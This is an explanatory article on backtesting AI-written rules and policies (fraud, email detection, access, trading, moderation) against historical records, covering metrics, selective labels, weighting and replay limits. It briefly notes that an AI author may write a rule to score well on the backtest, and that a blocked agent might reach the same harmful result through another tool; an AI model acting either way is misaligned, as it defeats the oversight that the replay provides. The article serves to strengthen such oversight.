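# Backtesting AI-written rules and policies on historical data

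## What a backtest of an AI-written rule is

To backtest a decision rule is to run it on past cases and compare what it would have decided with how those cases turned out. Investment firms backtest trading strategies before committing money to them, and fraud and security teams backtest the rules that block payments or flag emails. AI systems now write such rules too. Here, a rule is any written logic or policy that decides cases automatically, from one line of code to many pages of prose, and the AI author is the model or agent that writes or revises it.

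### The basic procedure

The payments company Stripe runs a backtest whenever a merchant adds a rule to Radar, its fraud-screening product. A language-model assistant in Radar's rule editor can write the rule for the merchant. Stripe's guide for merchants, *Fraud prevention rules*, gives "Block Discover card payments of more than $1000" as a sample request. The assistant returns a rule in Radar's own syntax, and the merchant can ask for adjustments or click "Test rule" to simulate it on the last six months of charges. One more click adds the rule, which then applies to future payments.

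Those few clicks cover most of the procedure. The merchant first freezes the rule, because editing it after the test produces a different, untested rule. The merchant would then choose the record, meaning the historical data and any known outcomes, but Stripe has already set it at six months. Next, the software replays the record by running the rule over it in time order and noting what the rule would have decided in each case. A backtest consists of this replay and the scoring of its results.

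Stripe compares a rule's decisions with outcomes by sorting the matching payments into four groups. For a rule that blocks payments, the first group contains the likely catches, which are payments that the cardholder disputed or that drew an early fraud warning, a notice that the card issuer suspects fraud. The second contains refunded payments, which are harder to interpret because merchants refund for many reasons, although the dashboard identifies refunds classified as fraudulent. The third contains payments that Radar had already blocked or the card issuer had declined. A block rule would have changed little for these payments, but it can still be useful because issuers may start approving fewer payments from a business that sends them many failing ones. The fourth contains payments that succeeded and that nobody has so far refunded or identified as fraudulent. Most of these presumably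 came from good customers whom the rule would have turned away.

After checking the totals, which give the number of customers affected, the merchant looks through the list of individual payments to see who those customers are. Stripe's guide describes a business that has a lot of fraud from outside the United States and writes a rule to block every foreign card, `if :card_country: != 'US'`. The rule is correctly written, but it also blocks many legitimate payments. The guide's improved version blocks a foreign card only if Radar also rates the payment's risk as elevated.

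The merchant then has to weigh the fraud a rule would stop against the good payments it would block, since Stripe warns that perfect rules are uncommon. Where the results look mixed, Stripe suggests sending the matching payments to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. A rule that performs well may still be unnecessary if an existing rule already covers the same payments. Rules that allow payments are harder to judge, because nobody knows which of the payments blocked in the past would have been fraudulent.

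### Kinds of rule

Security teams, like fraud teams, use AI to write rules. Sublime Security's *ADÉ* (short for Autonomous Detection Engineer) describes an email security agent that takes a malicious message the existing rules missed and writes a rule to detect that kind of attack, such as emails that hide JavaScript inside an attached image file. Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* describes a similar product that drafts detection rules from threat intelligence.

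An access policy specifies what a person or software agent may do. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a tool that converts a customer's English description of a policy into Cedar, a formal policy language. The tool became generally available in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The standard example in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lets a user called "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500.

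In trading, the rule is a strategy that turns data into decisions to buy or sell. The hedge fund Man Group's AlphaGPT system proposes trading signals, writes the code and runs the backtests before any human sees the output, according to AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*. By May 2026 the firm was trading real money on signals that AI had researched, backtested and proposed, according to Anthropic's *Building signals that trade themselves* (2026).

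Finally, content policies define which posts or advertisements a platform accepts. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes a one-sentence definition of a subject such as harassment, searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy. A second language model then uses the policy to classify posts as safe or unsafe. Because the policy's effect depends on the model that applies it, Wu and colleagues kept that model fixed and changed only the policy.

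### The measures

Scoring starts from labels, which are recorded judgements of what past cases really were, such as fraudulent or legitimate, malicious or harmless. The table below shows what an invented block rule would have done with 1,000 invented, labelled payments.

| | Label: fraud | Label: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the payment | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Rule lets the payment through | 5 | 970 | 975 |
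| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The 10 legitimate payments that the rule flags are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of bad cases that the rule flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at roughly 1 in every 1,000 payments. At that rate, a million payments would contain 1,000 frauds. If the invented rule kept the same recall and still flagged about 1% of legitimate payments, it would catch 750 of the frauds and raise about 10,200 false alarms. The same rule's precision would fall from 60% to about 7%. Even Radar, which by Stripe's figure wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments, blocks about as many legitimate payments at that base rate as there are fraudulent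 ones.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because it requires a count of the bad cases that the rule missed, and people often never learn about those. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), all Sublime Security staff, say in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* that security teams very rarely count misses: "we do not know what we do not know." Their experiment also shows that a rule can have high precision and still miss many bad cases. They removed rules written by human experts one at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base and gave the agent a single malicious email that the missing rule would have caught. They then ran both versions over about 45,000 emails. Across the eleven pairs of rules, the human rules made 3,411 matches in total, 3,345 of them malicious, while ADÉ's rules made 756, of which 740 were malicious. Both sets had 98% precision, but ADÉ's rules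 produced fewer than a quarter as many malicious matches. As Bertiger and colleagues point out, the comparison favoured the experts, who had written their rules to cover a broad behaviour and had a large collection of data to work from.

The removed rules served as a kind of holdout. A holdout is usually a part of the historical data that the AI author never sees and that people reserve for the final test. ADÉ's normal process shows why one is needed. The agent searches past email (14 days by default), studies the matches, revises the rule and searches again. The precision score that Sublime Security shows the customer comes from the last search, so it measures the rule on email the agent has already fitted it to, and the rule may be less precise on new email.

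Trading strategies need a different measure, because profits and losses vary in size and a count of right and wrong decisions ignores that. The usual one is the Sharpe ratio, which MathWorld's *Sharpe Ratio* defines as

S = (r − r_f) / σ

where r is the return on the portfolio, r_f is the return on a risk-free investment and σ is the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns. Analysts usually state it per year. A strategy that returns 10% a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. If the returns swing twice as widely around the same average, the ratio halves.

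### Why a replay counts as oversight

Evidence from software development suggests that people overseeing an AI author will not keep up with reading everything it writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of changes to about 84%.

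This did not visibly harm the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, though He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI repositories from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed changes with traces of AI authorship less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it.

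Both studies concern program code in general, and a fraud rule is much shorter than most programs, but writing time and review time compare in a similar way. AI Street reports that AlphaGPT produces viable research ideas in minutes, where a person needs days. Man Group still has developers inspect the code line by line before it goes into use. That is practical for a firm that adopts a limited number of signals and puts a lot of money behind each, but less practical for a security team that gets a new rule for every missed email.

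A replay is useful even when a team has time to read every rule, because it shows how a rule treats actual cases. The foreign-card rule, for example, reads well but gives bad results. A replay can also reveal errors in translating an instruction into a policy. AWS warns its customers that instructions of the form "Allow when A or B and C" can mean two different things. A reviewer who has the wrong meaning in mind may read the finished policy and approve it. A replay would show any recorded requests that the policy allows but the owner expected it to refuse. A second AI model can also review the text, but it may misread it in the same way as the first. A replay avoids that problem because it tests the policy on past requests, which don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

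A replay also misses any part of the rule that depends on a condition no case in the record meets, because that part never runs. A careful reader is more likely to notice it.

A customer's settings determine how far the backtest replaces human review. By default, a human approves each of ADÉ's rules, and Sublime Security notes that analysts can do this without writing the agent's query language by hand. Analysts who also can't read that language fluently have to rely mostly on the backtest results. Customers can also turn on automatic activation, which makes a rule live without approval if its precision reaches a set threshold, 99% by default. Sublime Security warns that a small number of matches can inflate the score. For example, a rule that matched one malicious email and nothing else has a precision of 100%.

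### How a backtest differs from other tests

Teams run several kinds of test before they trust a rule. For the refund policy from AWS, a syntax check would show whether the policy is valid Cedar code. In a unit test, an engineer would submit a made-up request and check the answer. A refund of $499 should go through, and one of $500 should not. Neither test uses real refunds.

In an attack simulation, someone plays the opponent. For example, a dishonest user who wants $2,000 might ask for five $400 refunds, all of which the policy as written would allow. Google's agent does something similar for security rules. It installs new rules and then generates synthetic logs to validate them, according to *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps* (Mitchell, 2026). Such a test can show that a rule fires on the attack its author imagined, but not how many harmless events would also trigger it,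 because the test includes no ordinary traffic.

A backtest shows how a refund policy would have handled the requests people actually made last quarter, including how many honest ones it would have refused. Elastic's *Validate and test rules*, a guide for security teams, recommends testing a rule on 7 to 14 days of data so that the record includes both weekdays and weekends. If the record contains events from an exercise in which colleagues posed as attackers, the guide also suggests confirming that the rule finds them.

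A live trial tests a rule on current traffic, which a historical record can't provide. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a form of shadow run in which the software logs a policy's decisions without enforcing them, so a team can see which live requests the policy would have refused. The team has to wait for the traffic to arrive, and then wait again to learn which requests were bad. A backtest covers months of cases in one run, and many of the outcomes are already known. The two methods complement each other. AWS's *start-policy-generation* advises customers to review AI-generated policies and test them in log-only mode before putting them into production.

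### The assumption under every backtest

Every backtest assumes that future cases will resemble the record, and that the record would have looked the same if the rule had been running. Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. Fraud patterns constantly change, according to Stripe's guide. A thief whose first payment fails may also try again with another card or a smaller amount, so a live block rule would have changed the payments the merchant now uses to test it. A large trading strategy has the same problem, because its orders would have moved the prices in the record.

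A backtest can therefore mislead when labels are missing or wrong, or when information from after the simulated date reaches the rule or its author (leakage). The rule may fit chance patterns in the record that will not recur (overfitting), or the best of many candidates may have scored highest by luck. The record may also lack the attack or the market conditions that matter, and opponents may adapt to the rule. Finally, the AI author may write the rule to score well on the backtest rather than to work in practice.

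## Preparing the historical record

A backtest provides no information about cases missing from the record and gives misleading results for cases recorded incorrectly. Before the first replay, the team has to decide how far back the record should go, which cases to include, which labels to trust and what information each case should carry. Access policies are the simplest to start with because a team can learn something from replaying them without labels.

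### Replaying access requests

Google Cloud's Policy Simulator tests changes to the policies that determine who may use which resources. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, the software retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days and checks each one under both the current policies and the proposed one. It then lists the attempts whose results differ, with labels such as "access revoked" when a user who has access now would lose it.

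The run under the current policies is necessary because colleagues may have changed other policies during the 90 days. Comparing the proposal with the original decisions in the log would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the new one. Google Cloud's separate simulator for deny policies makes that comparison, so its list can include access that another deny policy already blocks.

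Uber built a similar tool after an accidental policy change on a central service left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders. The tool replays past requests under the current and proposed policies and produces a report in about 30 seconds. About 10% of the policy changes that Uber's staff make by hand remove someone's access, and these changes trigger a replay automatically. A reviewer can run the replay again before approving a change, in case other edits have made the first report out of date. Reviewers can also test several pending changes together.

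Both tools show what would change, but people have to decide whether the change is good. For example, a revoked request may have come from a nightly backup or from a former employee whose account nobody closed.

### How far back to go

A 90-day record covers most routine work but not work that happens once a year. Suppose that in October an AI proposes removing seemingly unused permissions, including those of an account that runs the year-end bookkeeping job. The job last ran on 31 December, so the record contains none of its requests. The replay finds no difference, the company adopts the policy, and the job fails at the end of the year. According to Google Cloud's *Test role changes with Policy Simulator*, the command-line tool prints "No access changes found in the replay" when a replay finds no difference, which is accurate but covers only the requests in the log.

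The newest requests may be missing too. The log for deny policies typically lags the present by a few days, and by up to 15, so a service that went live last week may not appear. The results state the exact dates covered. Uber keeps 90 days of requests for policies on whole services but only 30 days for finer policies, such as those on single functions within a service, so the shorter record can miss a quarterly job.

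A longer record would include more of these rare jobs, but also requests from staff who have left and systems the company has since replaced. A written list of the rare jobs that matter is more dependable. Uber plans to let service owners write tests that every policy change must pass, such as a test that an important caller never loses access.

### Which cases to include

Size limits can shorten a record without changing its nominal dates. According to Google's overview, a simulation fails if the project or organisation has more than 5,000 log entries for the 90 days. Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, a command reference last updated in May 2026, instead describes a replay of the most recent 1,000 entries. Failure is safer because the user knows that no test took place. With a cut-off at 1,000 entries, a project that logs 1,000 attempts a day would be tested on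 only one day of records, even though the test is labelled as covering 90 days.

The historical record omits some kinds of case. Policy Simulator cannot retrieve logs for many types of resource, and it lists the affected permissions as untested. It also marks a result as unknown if the person running the test lacks permission to view all the relevant policies or group memberships. In Google's sample output, a count of definite losses would include only one permission for one user, but that user might lose two others, and the tool could not fully test eight more removed permissions.

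Other gaps do not appear in the results. A program can give a user a temporary token that passes on part of the program's access. If a new policy takes that access away from the program, the user loses it too, but the simulator does not report the user's loss.

Teams also reduce the record to save time. Uber stores each distinct combination of actor, action and resource once and discards how often and when it occurred. This is enough to test who may do what but not to test a limit on frequency, because the dishonest user who asks for five $400 refunds would appear as a single refund request.

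In fraud and security records, repeated events can make a rule look more effective than it is. Suppose an email record contains 520 malicious messages, of which 500 are copies from one campaign and 20 are separate attacks. A rule that catches only the campaign has a recall of 96% if the team counts messages, but about 5% (1 of 21) if it counts incidents. The second figure is a better guide to how the rule will handle the next attack. A sensible compromise is to keep every event in the record, so that rules about frequency still work, but group related events and score each group once.

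The right way to group records depends on the field. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat, who managed a product group at Stripe, recommended treating a whole checkout session as one event because a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. In trading, the unit may be the day. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of market simulations for *LOB-Impact Benchmark* and found that extra runs could not make up for too few trading days. With fewer than five days, the margin of error was often narrower than with the full 20, but it contained the full-sample value only 40–68% of the time.

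### Outcomes that nobody observed

Fraud rules, unlike access policies, need labels, and the old rule determines which payments can get one. A cardholder may later dispute a payment that went through, but nobody finds out whether a payment the old rule blocked was fraud. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors have long known a version of it as verification bias, which arises because they confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test.

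The gap affects lenient rules more than strict ones. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment data showed which was right when the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no such data when it would have approved a loan that an officer had refused. Stripe's allow rules have the same gap. The test summary counts "overrides", which are payments that Radar blocked and the new rule would let through, but doesn't count how many of them were fraudulent.

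D’Amour also shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Count each wrongly approved loan as a cost of 1 and each wrongly refused loan as a cost of ℓ. Let P be the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the AI system would approve. If all of them would default, the AI system adds a cost of P. If all of them would repay, it saves a cost of ℓP. The difference between the two systems therefore lies in a range of width

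(1 + ℓ) × P

and more data of the same kind will not narrow it. If P is 10% and both mistakes cost the same, the AI system could make anywhere from 10 more to 10 fewer mistakes per 100 applicants on this group alone.

Some teams avoid the problem by scoring only the labelled cases, but the resulting score applies to a different population. Testing credit models only on approved applicants has produced wrong estimates of their accuracy for applicants as a whole, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

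Selective labels can also make an effective rule look unnecessary. Manapat describes how Stripe trained a fraud model, put it into use, and a year later trained another in the same way on newer data. The second model scored much worse. Manapat attributes most of the drop to the first model, which had blocked so much fraud that the new data contained few labelled examples of it. An AI that writes rules from such a record could drop the condition that was stopping the fraud, and the backtest would show no loss.

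### Letting a random share through

A company can learn what would have happened in blocked cases by letting a few of them through at random. Suppose a fraud rule flags 10,000 payments, the company releases 100 of them at random, and 30 prove fraudulent. The best estimate is that 30% of all the flagged payments were fraudulent, or about 3,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 21% to 40%, so the true number is probably between 2,100 and 4,000.

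This also makes it possible to estimate recall. If disputes reveal another 1,000 frauds among the payments that the rule let through, there were about 4,000 frauds in total, and the rule caught about 75% of them. The interval for the released payments gives a recall of between 68% and 80%.

The estimate is much less certain for a new rule that affects only some of the blocked payments. Suppose an AI proposes exempting returning customers, and a replay shows that this would unblock 4,000 of the 10,000 blocked payments. About 40 of the released payments would belong to that group. If 2 of those were fraudulent, the estimated fraud rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 17%, so the exemption could let through anywhere from a few dozen to nearly 700 fraudulent payments.

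Releasing more payments narrows the interval, but it costs money. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many releases, which in this example means letting through about 120 frauds instead of 30. To learn the most from a given budget, Manapat suggests releasing many payments that score just above the blocking threshold and very few whose scores indicate almost certain fraud. *Hidden Tails* (2026) formalises a similar idea, ranking hidden outcomes by how much uncertainty revealing each one would remove per unit of cost.

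### Weighting the released cases

Once some payments have a higher chance of release than others, a simple percentage no longer works. Each released payment has to stand in for the similar ones that stayed blocked. The estimate of total fraud among the flagged payments becomes

Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum runs over the released payments, yᵢ is 1 if payment i was fraudulent and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability with which the company released it. In the example every pᵢ is 0.01, so each fraud counts 100 times and the total is 30 × 100 = 3,000. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting, the propensity being the probability of the decision that was actually made.

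The general form estimates the average result of a new rule from decisions that an old system made:

V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged cases, xᵢ is the information the old system had about case i, aᵢ is the decision it made and rᵢ is the result. The denominator is the probability that the old system would make that decision, and the numerator is the probability that the new rule would. A fixed rule has no randomness, so the numerator is 1 where the rule agrees with the logged decision and 0 where it doesn't. Only the cases of agreement count, and each gets more weight if the old system was unlikely to make that decision.

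The formula gives an unbiased answer only if the old system had some chance of making every decision that the new rule would make. If a company never releases flagged payments above $5,000, no weighting can show how many of those were honest. The log must also contain the right probabilities. The cases must not influence one another, so a company should release or block a whole checkout session together. Even then, very small probabilities make the result unstable, because a payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000. Manapat reports that Stripe's estimates jumped when a single payment with a huge weight entered or left the 90-day window.

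With enough data, the method can work well. The payments company Adyen uses a system that adjusts payment details to make the customer's bank more likely to approve the payment. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, compared inverse-propensity estimates with a year of live tests and found a correlation above 0.8 in every week. Most logged decisions involved no randomness, so Egg used the small share of traffic on which the system chose at random. The estimates became stable at around a million transactions. Estimates from a model trained to predict the results directly correlated negatively with the live tests. Adyen still runs a live test on any variant that looks promising.

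A simpler method works when the logged choices were uniformly random. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested ways of choosing the main story on Yahoo's front page, using visits for which the site had picked one of about 20 articles at random. Its replay estimator goes through the log visit by visit, keeping only the visits where the new policy picks the article that the visitor actually saw. The share of kept visits with a click is the estimate of the new policy's click rate. This is the same weighting in another form, since every kept visit has the same weight.

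With K articles, the method keeps about one visit in K, so 40 million visits and 20 articles leave about 2 million. For a fixed policy, the error is proportional to √(K/L), where L is the number of logged visits. Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one article by the same user as a single visit, and the estimated click rates were then close to those Yahoo measured live.

The proof requires that visits be independent and that the mix of visitors and articles stay the same over time. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that news badly violates the second condition, because an article lasts from a few hours to two days and loses appeal as it ages. A policy that learns as it goes sees only one visit in K during the replay, so the news appears to age K times as fast. This doesn't affect a fixed rule. Fraud teams have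 a more basic problem, because choosing uniformly at random would mean blocking half of all payments, so they instead release a small share of blocked payments and use weights.

### Late and wrong labels

A payment's label can arrive long after the payment. Cardholders may take weeks or months to notice a fraud, so some payments that Stripe counts as "succeeded" may later turn out to be fraudulent. If a rule misses a new kind of fraud, its recall looks fine until the disputes come in. Manapat's solution was a 60-day buffer, so a team training a model on 31 December would use payments only up to the end of October. The record should hold the date of each event and the date its label arrived. The team can then check how many labels usually arrive after 30, 60 or 90 days and set its own buffer.

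The other information in a case is also tied to a date. Testing a rule that gives administrators extra rights requires a record of who was an administrator at the time of the request, and today's staff list may be wrong for that date. Uber's simulator can't yet test policies that depend on such attributes, because it may not have access to the systems that store them. Leakage is the opposite error and needs separate checks.

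Some labels are wrong. Cardholders sometimes dispute payments they made themselves. Labels may also reflect an older content policy, or an attacker may have corrupted them. Other labels measure a substitute for what the team cares about. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives the example of using the cost of a patient's care as a measure of the patient's need. It advises documenting who chose the labels, how they were produced, and which ones depend on individual discretion or a substitute measure.

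A label based on the final outcome can hide a bad decision. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that handled simulated airline requests. In one case, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning, so it would qualify for a refund under a 24-hour rule. The agent cancels without checking the date. If the customer told the truth, the booking database ends up correct and the conversation is scored as a success. Across six models, 8–17% of the conversations in which an agent changed any data had a correct outcome despite a skipped check. In a record labelled by outcome, a rule that blocked unchecked cancellations would appear to raise a false alarm whenever the customer had told the truth.

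### After the rule's first intervention

Random release can supply missing outcomes but not events that never took place. All the methods above assume that the decision in one case doesn't affect other cases. Once a new rule makes a decision that differs from the recorded one, that assumption may fail for the rest of the record.

An AI agent works by making tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things such as read a file or cancel a booking. A log of these calls in order is called a trace. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a software library that can replay a trace under a new policy. The library judges each call in turn and counts how many the policy would allow, deny or send to a human for approval. It doesn't run the tools or the agent, so the replay doesn't show how the agent would react to a denial.

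Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, a framework in which a language model turns a company's written policy into short programs called guards, which check each data-changing call before it runs. In live use, when a guard finds a violation, it blocks the call and the framework prompts the agent to revise its plan.

Suppose a recorded trace contains four calls: the agent looks up a customer, cancels a booking, pays a refund and sends a confirmation. A new guard would deny the cancellation. A live agent might then have looked for travel insurance, offered another flight or tried to get the same result with a different tool. The trace contains none of those calls, only the refund and confirmation that followed a cancellation the guard would have blocked. If the agent's workaround would have done the same harm, the replay still counts that harm as prevented.

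The replay is valid up to and including the first denial in each trace. A careful team would cut the trace there and treat the rest as unknown. The share of ordinary tasks with at least one denial still shows how often the rule would interrupt legitimate work, but it is a much weaker guide to how much harm the rule would prevent. The library judges calls in their original order so that a rule that counts failures behaves consistently, but after the first denial the count may include calls the agent would never have made.

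In trading, the first order has a similar effect, because a large purchase pushes up the price. Nigmatulin and colleagues give the usual approximation, known as the square-root law:

I = σ × Y × √(Q/V)

where I is the expected price change, σ is the daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's trading volume and Y is a constant that studies put at around 0.5. For a stock with a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%, and an order for 10% moves it by about 0.32%. A backtest at the recorded prices leaves this cost out. A strategy that expects to gain 0.1% on each large order would look profitable in the backtest and lose money in the market.

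Even a replay that includes the new order in the market can produce wrong prices afterwards. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, inserted large orders into a recording of real ones. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the other orders arrived as before. In a simulated market whose traders could respond, the price settled at a new level. Balch and colleagues say this result fits existing models of price impact better, though nobody can check it by rerunning a real market without the order.

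Small orders distort a backtest less. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) describes the assumption that the market does not react as mild when a strategy accounts for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%. For larger orders, traders can use simulators in which the market responds to their trades. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, built one because a simulator that does not react to its user's orders "overstates profits and understates risk." AI-based simulators are improving but still differ from real markets. In the five that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested, prices responded to large orders but did not recover afterwards, as real prices partly do.

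## Running the replay and judging a detection or fraud rule

Once the record is ready, running a rule over it is quick. SC Media's *Mars Security launches real-time threat intelligence to detection platform* (2026) describes a product that turns newly published threat reports into detection rules within minutes and tests each rule on 30 days of a customer's logs before deploying it. Judging the result is harder, because even a record of millions of events may contain only a few dozen attacks or frauds.

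### Comparing the old rule with the new one

When an AI revises a rule, the team should replay both versions over the same record and sort the flagged cases by which version flagged them. The table below does this for an invented fraud rule. The old version sent payments to a human reviewer instead of blocking them, so the flagged payments have labels.

| | Fraud | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions flag the payment | 510 | 240 |
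| Only the old version flags it | 90 | 60 |
| Only the new version flags it | 110 | 40 |

Each version flags 900 payments. The old one catches 600 frauds and the new one 620, so the new version has slightly better precision and recall. But the totals don't show the 90 frauds that only the old version caught. Suppose a reviewer finds that 80 of these were gift-card purchases, which the new version missed because the AI author had dropped a condition about gift cards. Thieves could exploit that gap, so the team should restore the condition before adopting the rest of the revision. Finding the gap takes 300 reviews, because the team can skip the 750 payments that both versions flag.

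McNemar's test uses the same rows to check whether the improvement could be luck. Of the 200 frauds that only one version caught, the new version caught 110 and the old one caught 90. If the versions were equally good, each of those frauds would be like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the difference would be √200, or about 14. The actual difference of 20 is 1.4 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

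Side-by-side replay matters most when an AI removes or merges rules. *RuleGenie* (2025) describes a system that helps security teams trim large rule sets by finding the most similar rules and having a language model compare their threat coverage. Rules that look redundant as text can still match different events. Replaying historical data through both the full and trimmed sets would show any attacks that only a deleted rule had caught.

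Security products differ in whether a replay creates real alerts. Datadog's *Historical Jobs* describes a one-time run of a detection rule over stored logs. The run returns lightweight results, which an analyst can promote to real alerts. Elastic offers a preview that creates no alerts, and a manual run for rules already in use that creates real alerts and triggers most of the rule's actions. A team that picks the manual run by mistake could page its colleagues about an event from last month. Elastic suggests silencing the rule's actions first or testing in a separate workspace.

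### Rules that never fire and rules that fire constantly

Many AI-written rules fail in ways that a replay exposes within minutes. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) studied rules in Sigma, a common format that teams can translate into their own system's query language. They found that general-purpose language models often produce invalid files, name the wrong log source, use fields that the logs don't have or write overly broad conditions. A syntax check reliably finds only the invalid files. Several models they tested wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic.

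A rule that requires a nonexistent field usually matches nothing. A correct rule also matches nothing if the attack never took place or the logs it needs never reached the system, so Elastic advises checking the data sources whenever a rule unexpectedly returns no results. Adding the rule's conditions one at a time helps distinguish these cases. For example, *From Texts to Rules* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for detecting attackers who remove Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus. The rule has three conditions: the program is PowerShell, the command contains "Uninstall-WindowsFeature" or "Remove-WindowsFeature", and the command contains "Windows-Defender". At a company that uses PowerShell every day, the first condition alone should match thousands of events. If it matches none, the field name or the log source is probably wrong. If it matches thousands, adding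 the second condition leaves a handful, and adding the third leaves none, then the rule probably works and nobody removed Defender during that period.

A wrong field name can also go unnoticed in a rule that does fire. If a rule matches on either of two warning signs and the field name for one is wrong, the other still produces matches and the total looks normal. If the wrong name is in an exception, such as one for the backup server, the exception never applies and the rule flags every backup. Counting the matches for each condition separately reveals both errors.

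Overly broad rules, by contrast, flag too much legitimate activity. Elastic gives the example of cloud servers that download files with curl and wget. Attackers use these standard tools, but so do package installers, build systems and security scanners, and a rule that checks only the tool's name and the web address would flag them all. Elastic provides a query that ranks download destinations by volume, so a team can see what such a rule would flag before enabling it.

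### Alerts per day

For less obvious cases, the team needs an estimate of how many alerts the rule will raise and how many of them will be real. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the rule flags. Then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If a company logs 10 million events a day and 20 of them are malicious, a rule with 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% raises 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is under 2%. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, reviewing one day's alerts takes about 170 hours.

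Better recall would hardly help, because a rule that caught all 20 malicious events would still have a precision of only 2%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8 per million events, roughly a 55th of its present level. A security team therefore learns little from a statement such as "the rule is 99.99% accurate on harmless events" until it multiplies the implied false-alarm rate by the daily volume.

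The team can calculate the average number of alerts per day without any labels by dividing the replay's matches by the number of days. It should also look at the day with the most matches. A rule with 280 matches in 14 days averages 20 a day, but if 260 of them fell on the day of a software update, the analysts would miss whatever else happened that day. Some systems group repeated alerts into one, and Elastic's preview shows how this grouping would change the count.

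How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows a flag. Bertiger and colleagues explain that Sublime Security's expert rules usually pass a flagged email to a model or a human analyst for review rather than triggering an action themselves, so the company does not expect perfect precision. A fraud rule that blocks payments has no second review, so each false alarm turns away a customer.

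### What a handful of incidents can prove

Recall is usually the weakest part of the evidence, because most records contain few confirmed attacks. Suppose a rule catches all 20 of the independent attacks in the record. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of a perfect result on n attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

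m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test contains 20 attacks, a rule that misses about 14% of attacks, or one in seven, would still catch all 20 in about one test out of twenty.

| Attacks in the record, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss among the 20 attacks raises the limit to about 22%. The attacks must also be independent. Twenty emails from one campaign count as one attack, and the formula then gives a limit of 95%.

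For larger samples, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small m, the logarithm of 1 − m is about −m. The shortcut also applies to false alarms. If a rule raises no false alarms on 30,000 harmless events, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/30,000, or 0.01%, the rate that produced 1,000 false alarms a day in the earlier example.

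Harmless events are rarely independent either, because the same scheduled jobs and employees keep generating them. A more cautious team would count days instead of events. After 14 days without a false alarm, the exact formula still allows for false alarms on up to 19% of days.

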